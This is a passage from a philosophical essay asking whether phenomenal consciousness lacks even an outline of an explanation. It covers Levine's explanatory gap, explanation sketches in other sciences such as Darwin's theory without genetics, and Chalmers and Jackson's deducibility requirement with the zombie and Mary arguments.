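# Explaining consciousness: whether it takes a story of how consciousness emerges, and what would count as an outline of one

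## What is missing when people say consciousness is unexplained?

Phenomenal consciousness is inner experience. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The wording comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who made it familiar in 1974. Almost everyone agrees that experience depends in some way on the brain, but philosophers disagree about whether an account of the brain could ever explain it. Many hold that nobody has produced even a rough sketch of such an explanation. Whether they are right, and what follows if they are, depends on what the explanation would have to do.

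When a cook puts a hand down on a hot pan, receptors in the skin fire, signals run up the nerves to the spinal cord and brain, and the arm jerks back. The cook swears and keeps the hand away from the stove for an hour. Someone with good enough instruments could follow all of that from outside. But the cook also feels pain, and the puzzle is why that experience comes along with the rest. In *Consciousness*, Frankish introduces the question to beginners in much the same way, asking them to recall their most intense pain and then consider how nerve impulses and electrochemical changes in brain cells could have produced a feeling at all.

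Having an experience is different from thinking about it. In his encyclopedia entry *Consciousness, Philosophical Issues about*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines two infants in pain, only one of whom has a thought about the pain. Both infants feel pain, and that feeling is what needs explaining.

### The easy problems and the hard one

People also use the word "consciousness" for a range of abilities, which David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, distinguished from experience. His list includes telling stimuli apart and reacting to them, combining information, reporting one's own mental states, directing attention, controlling behaviour deliberately, and being awake rather than asleep. He called explaining these the "easy problems", though he guessed that working out the details would take a century or two.

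Chalmers calls some problems of consciousness easy because each concerns a function, by which he means any causal role in producing behaviour. To explain how people report their mental states, for example, a scientist has to find the mechanism that retrieves information about those states and makes it available for speech. Once the mechanism is known, the explanation is mostly complete. He compares this to explaining the gene. Someone who accepts that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word, because to be a gene just is to do that job. But according to Chalmers, someone can accept that science has explained how a burned cook's brain detects the heat, withdraws the hand and produces the swearing, and still ask why any of this hurts without misunderstanding any words. That remaining question is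 the hard problem of consciousness.

If the word "pain" referred to whatever does a certain job, as "gene" does, no hard problem would remain once the easy ones were solved. Some philosophers think "pain" does work this way.

Chalmers applied this point to a theory of the time, Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that the basis of consciousness lies in oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex. Groups of neurons representing an object's colour would fire in step with groups representing its shape, binding the two pieces of information together. If every detail of this were right, researchers would know how the brain binds information and perhaps how it holds the result in memory, but not why there is anything it is like to have bound information in one's head. In a 1992 interview that Chalmers quotes, Koch proposed leaving subjective feelings aside, since they might have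 no scientific solution, and working on something more tractable.

### The mill, the djinn and the C-fibres

The complaint that consciousness is unexplained is much older than brain science. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, Leibniz imagines a machine built to think, feel and perceive. If it were enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it like a mill, the visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

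The thought experiment alone does not establish Leibniz's conclusion. A visitor to an enlarged calculating machine would also see only wheels, yet the wheels explain the adding, as the visitor would realize after working out what adding requires. Leibniz needs a further reason to think that no description of the parts, however well understood, could explain perception. Scholars disagree about what his reason was. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, reports that some readers find an argument from inexplicability in the passage, while others find one from the unity of the perceiving subject. Later writers have used the mill to argue about experience in particular, whereas Leibniz used "perception" for any state that represents many things in one, including some the perceiver is unaware of.

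The other stock image comes from the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley. In a line quoted in Block's *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, he said that the way a state of consciousness results from irritating nervous tissue is "just as unaccountable" as the djinn's appearance when Aladdin rubbed his lamp. The image fits because Aladdin knows that rubbing the lamp will bring a djinn, but not why it does, or why it brings a djinn rather than something else. Similarly, an anaesthetist may know very well which changes in the nervous system end pain without knowing why those changes have anything to do with feeling.

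It was Joseph Levine who gave the complaint its modern name, the explanatory gap. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre. Not all pain consists in their firing, but this doesn't undermine the example because, as Polger and Sufka point out, philosophers mostly use the term as a placeholder for whatever process neuroscientists eventually settle on.

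Before anyone knew about molecules, people knew heat by what it does, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand, making some gases rise and producing sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could do the physical part of this. According to Levine, that causal role was all there was to the notion of heat, so once people understand how molecules fill it, they have nothing left to ask. Pain also has a causal role, which is to warn of damage and make people pull away, and the firing of C-fibres may explain how it does this. But the concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres makes it fit that feeling better than some other feeling, or none. Levine makes the same point about colour. Call the brain's processing of a ripe apple R and its processing of a cucumber G. Imagining that G accompanies the experience of red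 is as easy as imagining that R does.

One might object that molecular motion does not explain why heat feels warm. Levine agrees. He thinks physics could explain heat so thoroughly because it left out the feeling of warmth, which is itself one of the experiences that nobody has explained.

Levine was reworking an argument by Saul Kripke against materialism, the older name for physicalism. Kripke had noticed that both statements seem as if they could have been false, although a true identity could not have been. This is easy to explain away for heat, because we are really imagining something that feels like heat but isn't. The same explanation fails for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Kripke took this as a reason to think the pain statement is false. Levine draws the weaker conclusion that the statement may well be true but leaves us unable to understand why C-fibre firing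 should feel like pain. As long as we can't understand that, we will still be able to imagine one without the other. The gap he describes is in our understanding, and he says explicitly that it does not refute materialism.

The explanatory gap still limits what we can learn about pain in other creatures. Aliens might behave as we do when hurt but have hydraulic nervous systems, in which valves open where our fibres fire. If we knew what makes C-fibre firing hurt, we could look for the same feature in the valves to find out whether the aliens feel pain. Without that knowledge, Levine argues, no evidence could decide between the hypothesis that pain is C-fibre firing and the hypothesis that it is either C-fibre firing or the opening of valves.

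Levine himself raises the objection that most weakens his case, which is that the link between C-fibres and pain might be a brute fact, meaning one that holds without further explanation. Physicists do not derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, and nobody concludes that falling bodies are a mystery. Levine admits that he cannot answer the objection properly without a theory of what makes a phenomenon intelligible, which he does not have. He does argue that experience occurs only in highly organised physical systems, and that it would be odd for brute facts to appear at that level rather than among the basic magnitudes of physics. This argument has some force against a materialist, who expects the higher levels to be intelligible in terms of the lower, but less against someone who is willing to add basic laws about experience to physics.

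### A missing outline

Block and Robert Stalnaker give the bluntest version of the complaint in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). They say that nobody has ever given "even a highly speculative, hypothetical, and incomplete account" that would show how experiences could belong to something physical.

A speculative, hypothetical, incomplete account of consciousness would only have to meet a very low standard. A speculative account needs no evidence yet, a hypothetical one may depend on suppositions that later turn out to be false, and an incomplete one may leave out most of the steps. Block and Stalnaker are therefore complaining that we lack even an outline, meaning an incomplete explanation that at least specifies what kind of thing does the explaining and where the gaps are. This goes further than complaining that the science is unfinished, since most sciences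 are unfinished and few people draw conclusions about the nature of reality from that.

Chalmers says of easy problems such as attention and verbal report that nobody is close to a complete explanation, but that scientists have a clear idea of how to get one. They are looking for a mechanism that performs the function. They may be wrong about which mechanism it is and know almost none of its parts, but they know what kind of explanation they need. If the charge is right, nobody knows even that much about experience. Block, in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, says an answer would have to explain why the neural basis of an experience is the basis of that experience rather than of another or of none.

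Whether anyone has explained consciousness depends on what one thinks needs explaining. Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, believe they have explained it. Block calls such views deflationist. A deflationist accepts that consciousness exists but analyses it in terms of behaviour, function, representation or thought, and by that standard there are explanations, some of them detailed. Block replies that all of them leave out the phenomenon. He thinks something could do everything that pain does and represent everything that pain represents, and still not hurt. His charge is therefore aimed at people who agree with him that experience is more than its function. Deflationists will reject the question he says is unanswered.

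### Failure so far and failure in principle

Block's encyclopedia entry separates two things people can mean when they say there is no outline of an explanation. The first, which he calls "Actual Failure", is that no one has been able to think of even a highly speculative answer. The second, "Principled Failure", is the suspicion that the available materials are the wrong kind to give one. Here he follows Nagel in reasoning that an explanation of experience would seem to require an objective account, which seems bound to leave out the subjectivity it was meant to explain. Block adds that we do not even know what would count as an explanation of this sort.

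Failure so far and failure in principle support different conclusions. A good idea next year could end a failure so far, and how much we can conclude from it depends on how long and how hard people have been trying, and with what tools. To say that explanation fails in principle is to make a claim about the tools themselves, which needs a separate argument. Leibniz made such a claim when he wrote that figures and motions could not explain perception. Chalmers also makes one. He argues that a description of physical structure and dynamics yields only more structure and dynamics, so it can explain whatever consists in structure and function. Experience, he argues, does not consist in those, and more neuroscience of the same sort will not change that. Huxley's remark about the djinn would fit either reading.

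The two can also support each other. We would expect a long run of failures if the materials were wrong, and Block himself says that the actual failure does not look accidental. But materials can be wrong only temporarily. He compares us to the philosophers before Socrates, who could not have understood how heat might be the kinetic energy of molecules because they lacked the concepts needed to frame either side of the equation. Perhaps our concepts are inadequate in the same way. Block finds nothing in the hard problem itself that shows science could not close the gap.

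### Physicalism, dualism and the main replies

Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or necessitated by the physical. "Necessitated" means that, given all the physical facts, the experiences could not have been absent or different. If physicalism is true, there could not have been a world physically identical to ours in which the cook burns a hand and feels nothing. Philosophers call such a cook a zombie. Dualism here means property dualism, the view that experience has properties that the physical facts neither constitute nor necessitate. It does not involve a soul that could exist apart from the body. A dualist can agree that burns reliably hurt, but attributes this to a psychophysical law, a law of nature linking physical states to experiences, which might have been different.

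Both sides can therefore accept every finding of neuroscience, and people on both sides admit that the gap exists. Block thinks we should accept physicalism tentatively unless something overturns it, although he concedes that there is little direct evidence for it.

Philosophers who respond to the complaint that consciousness is unexplained mostly give one of four replies. Deflationists say that the functions are all there is to explain, and illusionists, who hold a related but more radical view, say that we need to explain why experience seems to be anything more. Identity theorists say that an experience is a physical process, as water is H2O, so it makes no sense to ask why one accompanies the other. Colin McGinn says that there is an answer but that human minds cannot grasp it. Chalmers says that experience is fundamental, as mass and charge are, and that a theory of it should state the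 laws that connect it with physical processes instead of trying to derive it from them. He calls this view naturalistic dualism and grants that in one sense it does not explain why there is experience in the first place, but he replies that physics does not explain why there is matter either.

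## What makes an incomplete explanation acceptable in other sciences?

Philosophers who complain that nobody has even an outline of an explanation of consciousness are comparing it with other subjects, where scientists routinely work with outlines. Since the 1940s, philosophers have tried to say what makes some of these incomplete explanations worth having.

### Sketches

Carl Hempel introduced the term "explanation sketch" in a 1942 article about history. He believed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a description of the earlier conditions. Historians hardly ever do this. They might say that Poland could not prevent its first partition, in 1772, because it faced the combined power of Russia, Prussia and Austria, without mentioning any law. Karl Popper, who held a similar view and used this example, thought the law was too trivial to state: an army never beats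 a vastly larger one that is about as well armed and led. Hempel thought the laws were often very hard to state precisely. According to Dray's *Laws and Explanation in History*, Hempel held that a historian's sketch roughly indicates which laws and conditions matter, and that completing the explanation takes "further empirical research, for which the sketch suggests the direction".

An incomplete explanation counts as a sketch only if it suggests a direction for research. One of Hempel's examples of an explanation that fails this test was attributing a person's achievements to their mission in history. A historian who accepted that explanation would not know what evidence to look for next.

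Hempel's sketches are unfinished deductions, and even a finished deduction may not explain anything. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* lists the standard counterexamples. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, although one can calculate either from the other. A man who takes birth control pills does not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Someone who says that opium made a patient sleepy because opium makes people sleepy has only repeated what needed explaining. Because of problems like these, many philosophers of biology and neuroscience came to think that explaining something usually means describing the mechanism that produces it, which is a set of organised parts acting on one another.

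Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, gives the example of long-term potentiation, in which a connection between two nerve cells gets stronger with use. The sending cell releases a chemical, glutamate, which binds to NMDA receptors on the receiving cell. This exposes a channel in the receiving cell's membrane, but a magnesium ion blocks it while the cell is inactive. If signals arrive often enough, they stimulate another kind of receptor, AMPA, until the cell's voltage changes and the magnesium ion comes loose. Calcium then flows in and starts a chain of reactions that ends with the cell making more AMPA receptors, which strengthens the connection.

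If a researcher had discovered only that frequent signals "modify" the receiving cell, "modify" would be a filler term, a word that stands in for an activity nobody has described yet. Povich, following the philosopher Carl Craver, calls a description with filler terms or black boxes a mechanism sketch and counts it as a partial explanation. A mechanism schema also leaves things out, but ideally only details that are irrelevant to that type of mechanism. "DNA makes RNA makes protein" is a schema, and biologists who use it can supply the sequence of a particular gene when needed.

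"The brain gives rise to experience" also contains a filler term, "gives rise to". People who complain that there is no outline of an explanation are in effect saying that nobody knows what kind of activity that term stands for.

In other fields, people often do know what kind of thing is missing from an explanation. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins, which are chains of amino acids in a definite order. The diagram included the energy supply, the activation of the amino acids and the part of the cell that joins them together, but nothing in it put the amino acids in order, so biologists needed to find something that could. One early guess, that each amino acid fits into a hole of the right shape in a nucleic acid, was wrong, but it was the right kind of guess because it would have explained the order.

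### Possible explanations and actual ones

Povich points out that adding evidence to an explanation is different from adding detail. An explanation may be complete down to the last molecule and still be guesswork, while a sketch with large gaps may have good evidence behind it. Such guesswork can still be a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could come about without evidence that it does come about that way. Researchers have to fill in what is missing to turn a sketch into a schema, but a how-possibly account may become a how-actually account without any change to its wording, as long as it survives testing.

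Dray used "how-possibly" in a slightly different sense, which he illustrated with a baseball game in Victoria, British Columbia. A radio announcer said that a long ball was going to hit high up on the centre-field fence, and then that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not see how this was possible. Spectators at the ground had seen the fielder run up a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. Once the listeners knew about the ladder, they had their explanation, even if they still did not know why the fielder was trying so hard that day and knew of no law about fielders and ladders.

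According to Dray, to explain why something happened is to show that it had to happen, whereas a how-possibly explanation only removes a reason for thinking that it could not have. He insisted that a how-possibly explanation can be a complete answer to its own question. The platform in his example was really there, but in the later sense of the term, which is the one that matters for theories of consciousness, a how-possibly explanation may rely on something that nobody has observed.

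Block and Stalnaker said that there is not even a speculative, hypothetical and incomplete account of experience, which amounts to saying that there is not even a how-possibly sketch. Dray's example suggests asking what makes it seem impossible for a brain to have feelings. The radio listeners could say exactly what made the catch seem impossible, namely that people cannot jump twenty feet. Some of those who find consciousness baffling can also give a reason. Chalmers's is that physical descriptions yield only structure and dynamics, and a good reply to his argument would remove the apparent impossibility, as the ladder did for the catch. But others report only that they cannot imagine how a brain could have feelings, and it is much less clear what a how-possibly explanation would have to rebut in their case.

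### Natural selection before genetics

Charles Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859 without knowing how heredity works. He wanted to explain, among other things, why living things are so well suited to their ways of life. A woodpecker, for example, has the feet, tail, beak and tongue it needs to catch insects under bark.

Darwin had good evidence that members of a species differ from one another, that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and that far more are born than can survive. Pigeon fanciers had also produced strikingly different breeds just by choosing which birds to mate. He inferred that individuals whose differences helped them survive and reproduce would leave more offspring, that many of these offspring would share the helpful differences, and that over a very long time this would produce organs as well fitted to their use as a woodpecker's tongue.

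Darwin did not know why offspring resemble their parents or where new differences come from. He wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that "the laws governing inheritance are quite unknown."

This was a serious gap. Many of Darwin's contemporaries supposed that inheritance blends the parents' characteristics. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would dilute a rare and useful variation until almost nothing was left. If an animal differs from the rest by some amount *d*, it has to mate with an ordinary one, so its young will differ by *d*/2, their young by *d*/4, and so on. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher generalized the point. If *V* is the variance among the parents, a standard measure of how much they differ, and each offspring is the exact average of two parents who paired at random, then the variance among the offspring is (*V* + *V*)/4, or *V*/2. After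 ten generations, less than a thousandth of the original variance remains. Selection would soon have had no variation to act on unless new variation kept appearing at an enormous rate.

Darwin tried to fill the gap himself. In 1868 he proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules, and that these collect in the reproductive organs. His cousin Francis Galton tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and breeding from them, and found no effect on the young. (Darwin objected that he had never said the gemmules were in the blood.)

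Gregor Mendel had already published the beginnings of the right answer in 1866. When he crossed tall pea plants with short ones, all the offspring were tall, but about a quarter of the next generation were as short as their short grandparent. Whatever makes a pea plant short can therefore pass through a tall plant undiluted. Biologists took little notice of Mendel's work until 1900, and even then many saw it as a rival to Darwin's theory of gradual change. Fisher and others didn't work out in detail how selection acts on Mendel's factors until about 1930.

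Natural selection was a useful outline during those seventy years because people could see what kind of thing was missing. The theory could work only if heredity preserved useful differences over many generations, which is why Jenkin's objection had force. When Darwin's own proposal about heredity failed, the rest of the theory could stay as it was. People could also see why selection would fit organisms to their surroundings if heredity worked in the right way. A sceptic in 1860 could doubt that selection was strong enough to make a woodpecker and still understand why it would push in that direction.

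### Four tests of an outline

What these cases have in common suggests four things to ask of anyone who offers an outline:

1. Keep the original target, and do not switch to something nearby that is easier to explain.
2. Name what does the explaining.
3. Say why that would yield the target.
4. Mark the blanks, which should be ones that inquiry could fill.

The list is a working summary, and none of the philosophers discussed here proposes it as a standard. Darwin's theory of 1859 passes all four tests. His theory of gemmules also does quite well, although gemmules do not exist. He wanted to explain inheritance, said what carried it, gave a reason why young would resemble their parents, and left questions that Galton could try to answer through experiments on rabbits. So the tests can identify an outline, but they can't show whether it is true. The remark about opium fails because it gives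 no reason why opium would make anyone sleepy, and the appeal to a mission in history fails because it leaves nothing to investigate.

Philosophers of mind disagree mainly about the third test. Some think that explaining why brain activity would yield experience requires showing that the facts about experience follow logically from the physical facts. Others think a weaker connection would be enough. Identity theorists reject the test because they think the brain process is the experience, so there is no further step in which one yields the other. Physicists do not meet this test for their most basic laws, and few people consider that a flaw in physics.

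Crick and Koch's proposal about oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz shows what the third test adds. The oscillations were meant to solve the binding problem, which *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, by Block, illustrates with a red square and a blue circle drifting in opposite directions across someone's field of view. Separate parts of the brain deal with colour, shape and motion, so something has to keep the red with the square and not the circle. Crick and Koch propose that the cells representing the square fire in sync with one another but not with those representing the circle.

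Block accepts this as a sketch of how the brain might bind features together, though he mentions some evidence against it. As an account of binding, it passes all four tests. It addresses the original problem and identifies the oscillations as the solution. It is also clear why they would help, because a shared rhythm can mark several signals as belonging together. Researchers can then ask what keeps the cells in phase and how the rest of the brain uses the timing.

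As an account of experience, it fails the third test. Block says that nobody has produced the concepts that would let us explain why these oscillations underlie one experience and not another, or why they underlie any experience at all. He asks why there could not be brains just like ours, oscillations included, whose owners had different experiences or none. He does not claim that such brains are possible, but he says that no one has a clue why they are not. Even if Crick and Koch answered every remaining question about timing, they would be no closer to explaining this.

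Block thinks researchers understand thought better than consciousness. He says they have some idea, though still not a very good one, of why the neural basis of a thought is the basis of that thought. They have two research programmes, one treating thinking as operations on sentence-like symbols and the other as activity in networks of simple connected units. Both assume that thinking is a kind of computation.

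### Does an explanation have to remove the mystery?

Block may be asking for a feeling of understanding. Perhaps a theory could explain experience perfectly well without giving anyone the sense that it did. Rowlands develops this idea in *The Nature of Consciousness* (2001) against McGinn, who holds that no amount of knowledge about the brain would let us see how it produces consciousness. Rowlands distinguishes the truth of an explanation from its adequacy, and calls an explanation adequate if we can recognise it as one that might be true. He then asks whether an adequate explanation must also produce "epistemic satisfaction", the feeling people express by saying "Now I understand!"

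Some explanations make people feel that they see why a thing has the properties it does. Graphite, for example, consists of layers of carbon atoms arranged in hexagonal rings. Strong bonds hold each atom to three neighbours in its own layer, but only very weak forces hold one layer to the next, so the layers slide over each other. Most people who learn this feel that they see why graphite is soft and flaky, marks paper and works as a lubricant.

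Rowlands thinks the molecular explanation of solidity leaves questions open. Atoms in a solid form a rigid lattice, which helps to explain why the solid keeps its shape and doesn't pour. But a solid also keeps its volume, and he says a model made of balls and stiff wire can keep its shape without doing that. Many children also want to know how a solid thing can be mostly empty space. A teacher can go on to explain the bonds between the atoms, then electrons and the behaviour of waves, but Rowlands replies that the deeper laws need not be any more satisfying. We can still ask, for example, why the force of gravity between two bodies falls off with the square of the distance. If there are ultimate laws that everyone would find transparent, nobody has them yet, and people accept the explanation of solidity anyway.

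Rowlands suggests two reasons why people accept a rigid lattice as an explanation of solidity. One is that pupils learn at school to think "rigid lattice, therefore solid", and after enough years it seems natural. The other is that the explanation offers a good analogy. If heating a solid makes its atoms vibrate until their bonds loosen, and further heating loosens them more, then the difference between tight, loose and very loose bonds is something like the difference between a solid, a liquid and a gas. Rowlands calls the milder sense of enlightenment that comes from such an analogy "proto-epistemic satisfaction". He thinks it is all we should ask of an explanation of consciousness.

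By this standard, Rowlands sees some merit in Crick and Koch's proposal that neural oscillations bind information. A written description of a scene comes one word after another, while the visual experience comes all at once. This is something like the difference between separate and bound information. So the oscillations may give an adequate explanation of one feature of experience, its unity, even if the explanation turns out to be false. Rowlands expects other features to need their own explanations, just as a solid's rigidity and constant volume do. He agrees that Crick and Koch have not explained experience itself.

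The case of solidity shows that an explanation can be acceptable without being fully satisfying, but this may not help with consciousness. Someone puzzled about solidity can keep asking why until they reach the basic laws of physics, and then they find the laws themselves brute. A physicist can still show how solids behave given those laws. Block and Levine think the trouble with experience is in the step from the brain to the experience, and that it would remain even if every law of physics were perfectly clear.

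Rowlands replies that mechanisms are never more than correlations broken into smaller ones. His example is the children's game Mousetrap, in which pulling a lever makes a cage fall on a plastic mouse. The connection is baffling until one sees the steps in between, such as a ball dropping onto a plank and a little man flying into a bucket. Each step is another correlation, which people find easier to follow than the original. On this view, neuroscientists who look for ever finer correlations between brain activity and experience are already doing what explanation requires.

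But the steps in Mousetrap all involve plastic and metal objects pushing one another. No matter how many steps we divide the route from the retina to the experience of red into, one of them will have brain activity on one side and experience on the other, unless the two are the same thing. That step may be no easier to follow than the whole route. Rowlands himself is not very confident. He says at the start of the chapter that he has come to suspect McGinn is right or nearly right, and according to the abstract of a *Review of Mark Rowlands' The Nature of Consciousness*, he supports a position of that kind by the end of the book.

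### Prediction and control

McKilliam (2025) argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that philosophers of mind and philosophers of science mean different things by "understanding". Suppose a four-year-old asks why snowflakes have six sides. If an adult tells her about the angle between the hydrogen atoms in a water molecule, she gets relevant facts but no sense of understanding. If the adult instead says that elves in the clouds make snowflakes and like the number six, she may feel that she understands perfectly.

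Philosophers of science give little weight to the feeling of understanding. J. D. Trout, whom McKilliam quotes, calls it "so poisonous a combination of seduction and unreliability". He attributes it largely to hindsight and confirmation bias, and points out that people once felt they understood mental illness as possession by demons. Others, such as Stephen Grimm and Peter Lipton, think the feeling is sometimes a useful guide but agree that an explanation doesn't need it. According to McKilliam, philosophers of science value being able to use a theory to predict what a system will do in new conditions and to fix it when it breaks.

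An explanation has to offer more than prediction or simple control. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, as Povich notes, and turning its needle by hand will not change the weather. Aladdin can control his djinn, but he could not repair a broken lamp or say whether a tin one would work. Anaesthetists know more about consciousness than Aladdin does about djinns, and if neuroscientists could answer similar questions about consciousness, many philosophers of science would say they had explained it.

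McKilliam thinks that even this may be very difficult. To test a prediction about consciousness, researchers need to know whether it is present. When people can't simply tell them, researchers disagree about how to find out, as with some unresponsive patients, infants and fish. In such cases they are likely to rely on the theory they already favour, so the case cannot help them choose between theories.

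The study of temperature began with only the feeling of hot and cold. Investigators noticed that fluids expand when things feel hotter, built instruments on that basis, and eventually trusted the instruments over the feeling. Consciousness researchers could try something similar. In people, several abilities seem to depend on conscious processing, including quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish have the same group of abilities, and the procedures that switch them off in people also switch them off in fish, that would be evidence that fish are conscious. McKilliam doubts this will go as smoothly as it did with temperature, because there may be several overlapping groups of abilities and no agreement about which one matters.

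For someone who accepts prediction and control as the standard, the third test is too demanding, and the main thing consciousness science lacks is a reliable way of measuring consciousness. McKilliam says that this approach "sidesteps" the issues philosophers of mind care about. Most of them want an explanation that an ideally rational being could understand, rather than a feeling, and they usually take this to require that the facts about experience follow logically from facts about the brain. McKilliam grants that in the rest of science the facts being explained do seem to follow logically from the underlying facts, even though scientists rarely write out the derivation, and that the facts about experience still seem not to.

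## Must the facts about experience be deducible from the physical facts?

Philosophers who want the facts about experience to follow logically from the physical facts think ordinary scientific explanations already meet the same requirement, so they don't see it as special to consciousness. In their view, this is why a chemist's explanation of ice leaves no mystery.

### From molecules to ice

Lukewarm water takes the shape of its glass, but an ice cube keeps its own shape. Gertler gives the chemist's explanation in *Dualism*. A molecule of H2O has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and its electric charge is unevenly distributed, so neighbouring molecules attract one another. At low temperatures the bonds between them are tight, so the ice keeps its shape. In lukewarm water the bonds are looser, so the molecules slide past one another and the water takes the shape of the glass.

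Explanations like this follow a pattern that philosophers call functional reduction:

1. Analyse the target by its causal role. To be frozen is, roughly, to keep one's shape in a container and to lose it when warmed enough.
2. Find what fills the role. In ice, it is H2O molecules with tight bonds between them.
3. Deduce the target. Molecules bonded like that will keep their shape in a glass and lose it when warmed, so a lump of them is frozen.

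Finding the molecules is the only step that requires laboratory work. Anyone who knows what "frozen" means can describe the role, and reasoning is enough for the deduction.

When Levine compared pain with heat, he pointed out that the first step, analyzing pain by its causal role, seems to leave out the feeling.

### All the physical facts at once

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, state the requirement more exactly. They use four letters:

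- P stands for all the microphysical truths: what the fundamental things in the universe are, where they are at every moment, and what laws they obey.
- T stands for "that's all". It means that the world contains whatever P implies and nothing more.
- I stands for a statement of who and when one is.
- Q stands for all the truths about experience, including the truth that the cook's hand hurts.

They argue that physical facts can reductively explain experience only if (P & T & I) → Q is a priori. This means that someone who understood the concepts and could reason without limit could tell, without further observation, that if P, T and I are true then Q is true.

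T is included because a universe could have all our particles and some angels as well, so nobody could deduce from P alone that there are no angels. I is included because P doesn't specify where in the universe you are, like a map without a "you are here" marker. Some planet might have seas of XYZ, a different substance that looks and behaves just like water. Someone who knew P but not which planet she was on could not work out whether the stuff she calls water is H2O or XYZ.

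No human could take in all of P, but "a priori" concerns what can be known in principle. Chalmers and Jackson imagine a machine that stores the whole physical description, zooms in on any region and calculates what the larger objects there are made of and how they move. It also has a virtual reality device that lets the user see and feel those objects as people do. They think someone who began with no other information about the world could use the machine to find out where the water is, what it consists of and when it boils.

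The virtual reality device matters because we recognise water partly by how it looks and feels, which is also why Chalmers and Jackson add Q to the premises when they discuss ordinary facts. They claim that P, Q, T and I together entail the facts about water, life and so on. If the physical facts did not entail Q, experience would be the only thing we had to add to them to get all the other facts of this sort. In the paper, they leave open whether the physical facts do entail Q. Chalmers thinks they don't, and Jackson used to agree but had changed his mind by then.

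Chalmers and Jackson argue that an explanation should be a deduction from the physical facts alone by considering what a dualist can offer. A dualist who knew the psychophysical laws could deduce the cook's pain from the state of the cook's brain and a law that anyone whose brain is in that state feels pain. This explains something, but it leaves the law itself unexplained. In the case of ice, we don't need to add a law that molecules bonded in a certain way are frozen.

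### Zombies and Mary

If everyone were a zombie, like the cook who burns a hand and feels nothing, P and T would be true and Q false. Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that this description is coherent. If he is right, the physical facts do not entail Q, because even a perfect reasoner who knew them all could not rule out that everyone was a zombie.

If reasoning alone could not rule out zombies, the facts about experience would not be deducible from the physical facts, even if zombies could not really exist. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers points out that several arguments for dualism move from a gap of this kind in what we can know to a gap between physical processes and consciousness themselves. Many physicalists accept the first gap but deny the second.

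Other physicalists deny that zombies are even conceivable. People sometimes think they can conceive of something contradictory, such as a largest prime number. Someone who claimed to conceive of a world where all our H2O behaves just as it does here, but there is no water, would probably not have thought it through. Deflationists say the same about zombies. If being in pain is just being in a state with a certain causal role, then a physical duplicate of the cook has a state with that role and is in pain. The zombie case therefore cannot refute someone who already accepts a functional analysis of pain, and mostly shows how hard such an analysis is to believe.

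Jackson devised the other famous test in 1982, when he was still a dualist. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she goes out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. But if the physical facts entailed all the facts about experience, she should have been able to work this out in her room.

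Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. According to *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), which discusses a later essay of his on the case, he thinks we cannot properly imagine having full physical knowledge of colour vision, so our intuitions about her are worth little.

Mary is also a less direct test of the entailment than zombies are. Chalmers and Jackson say only that someone who has the relevant concepts could make the deduction, and Mary may lack a concept of the experience of red because she has never had one. Suppose, then, that someone shows her a red patch in her room without telling her what colour it is. She has now had the experience, and she already knows all about the brain processes that tomatoes and cucumbers cause. If she still can't work out which of the two processes goes with what she has just seen, the reason is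 no longer that she hasn't had the experience.

### Structure and dynamics

The zombie and Mary thought experiments give reason to think that the deduction fails, but they don't explain why. Chalmers's explanation is that physical accounts describe only structure and dynamics. Gertler quotes the philosopher Torin Alter's definition of a structural-dynamic description as one that is "analyzable in formal, spatiotemporal, and nomic terms". "Formal" covers logic and mathematics, and "nomic" covers laws and causes. The account of ice fits this definition because it describes only how molecules are built, where they are, and how they affect one another at different temperatures.

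The argument then goes like this:

1. Physical accounts describe only structure and dynamics.
2. From structure and dynamics one can deduce only more structure and dynamics.
3. What an experience is like is not just a matter of structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody could deduce what an experience is like from a physical account.

The third premise allows that experience has a structure. In Gertler's example, someone looking at a blue mug of steaming coffee sees shifting wisps of white above a still patch of blue. Experiences also have causes and effects, as when a pain makes someone say "ouch". The dualist claims that someone could know all of this about an experience and still not know what the blue looks like or how the pain feels. Deflationists reject this premise, and most of the argument's force depends on it.

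The first premise is also open to question. Gertler describes two definitions of the physical, both from the philosopher Daniel Stoljar. On one, a property is physical if it is the sort that physical theory describes. On the other, it is physical if a complete account of the intrinsic nature of ordinary physical objects would need to include it. Perhaps matter has an intrinsic nature that goes beyond the structure physicists describe. If so, someone could accept the argument and still call experience physical in the second sense. But they would concede that physics and neuroscience, as scientists now practise them, could not explain experience.

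### What an outline would need

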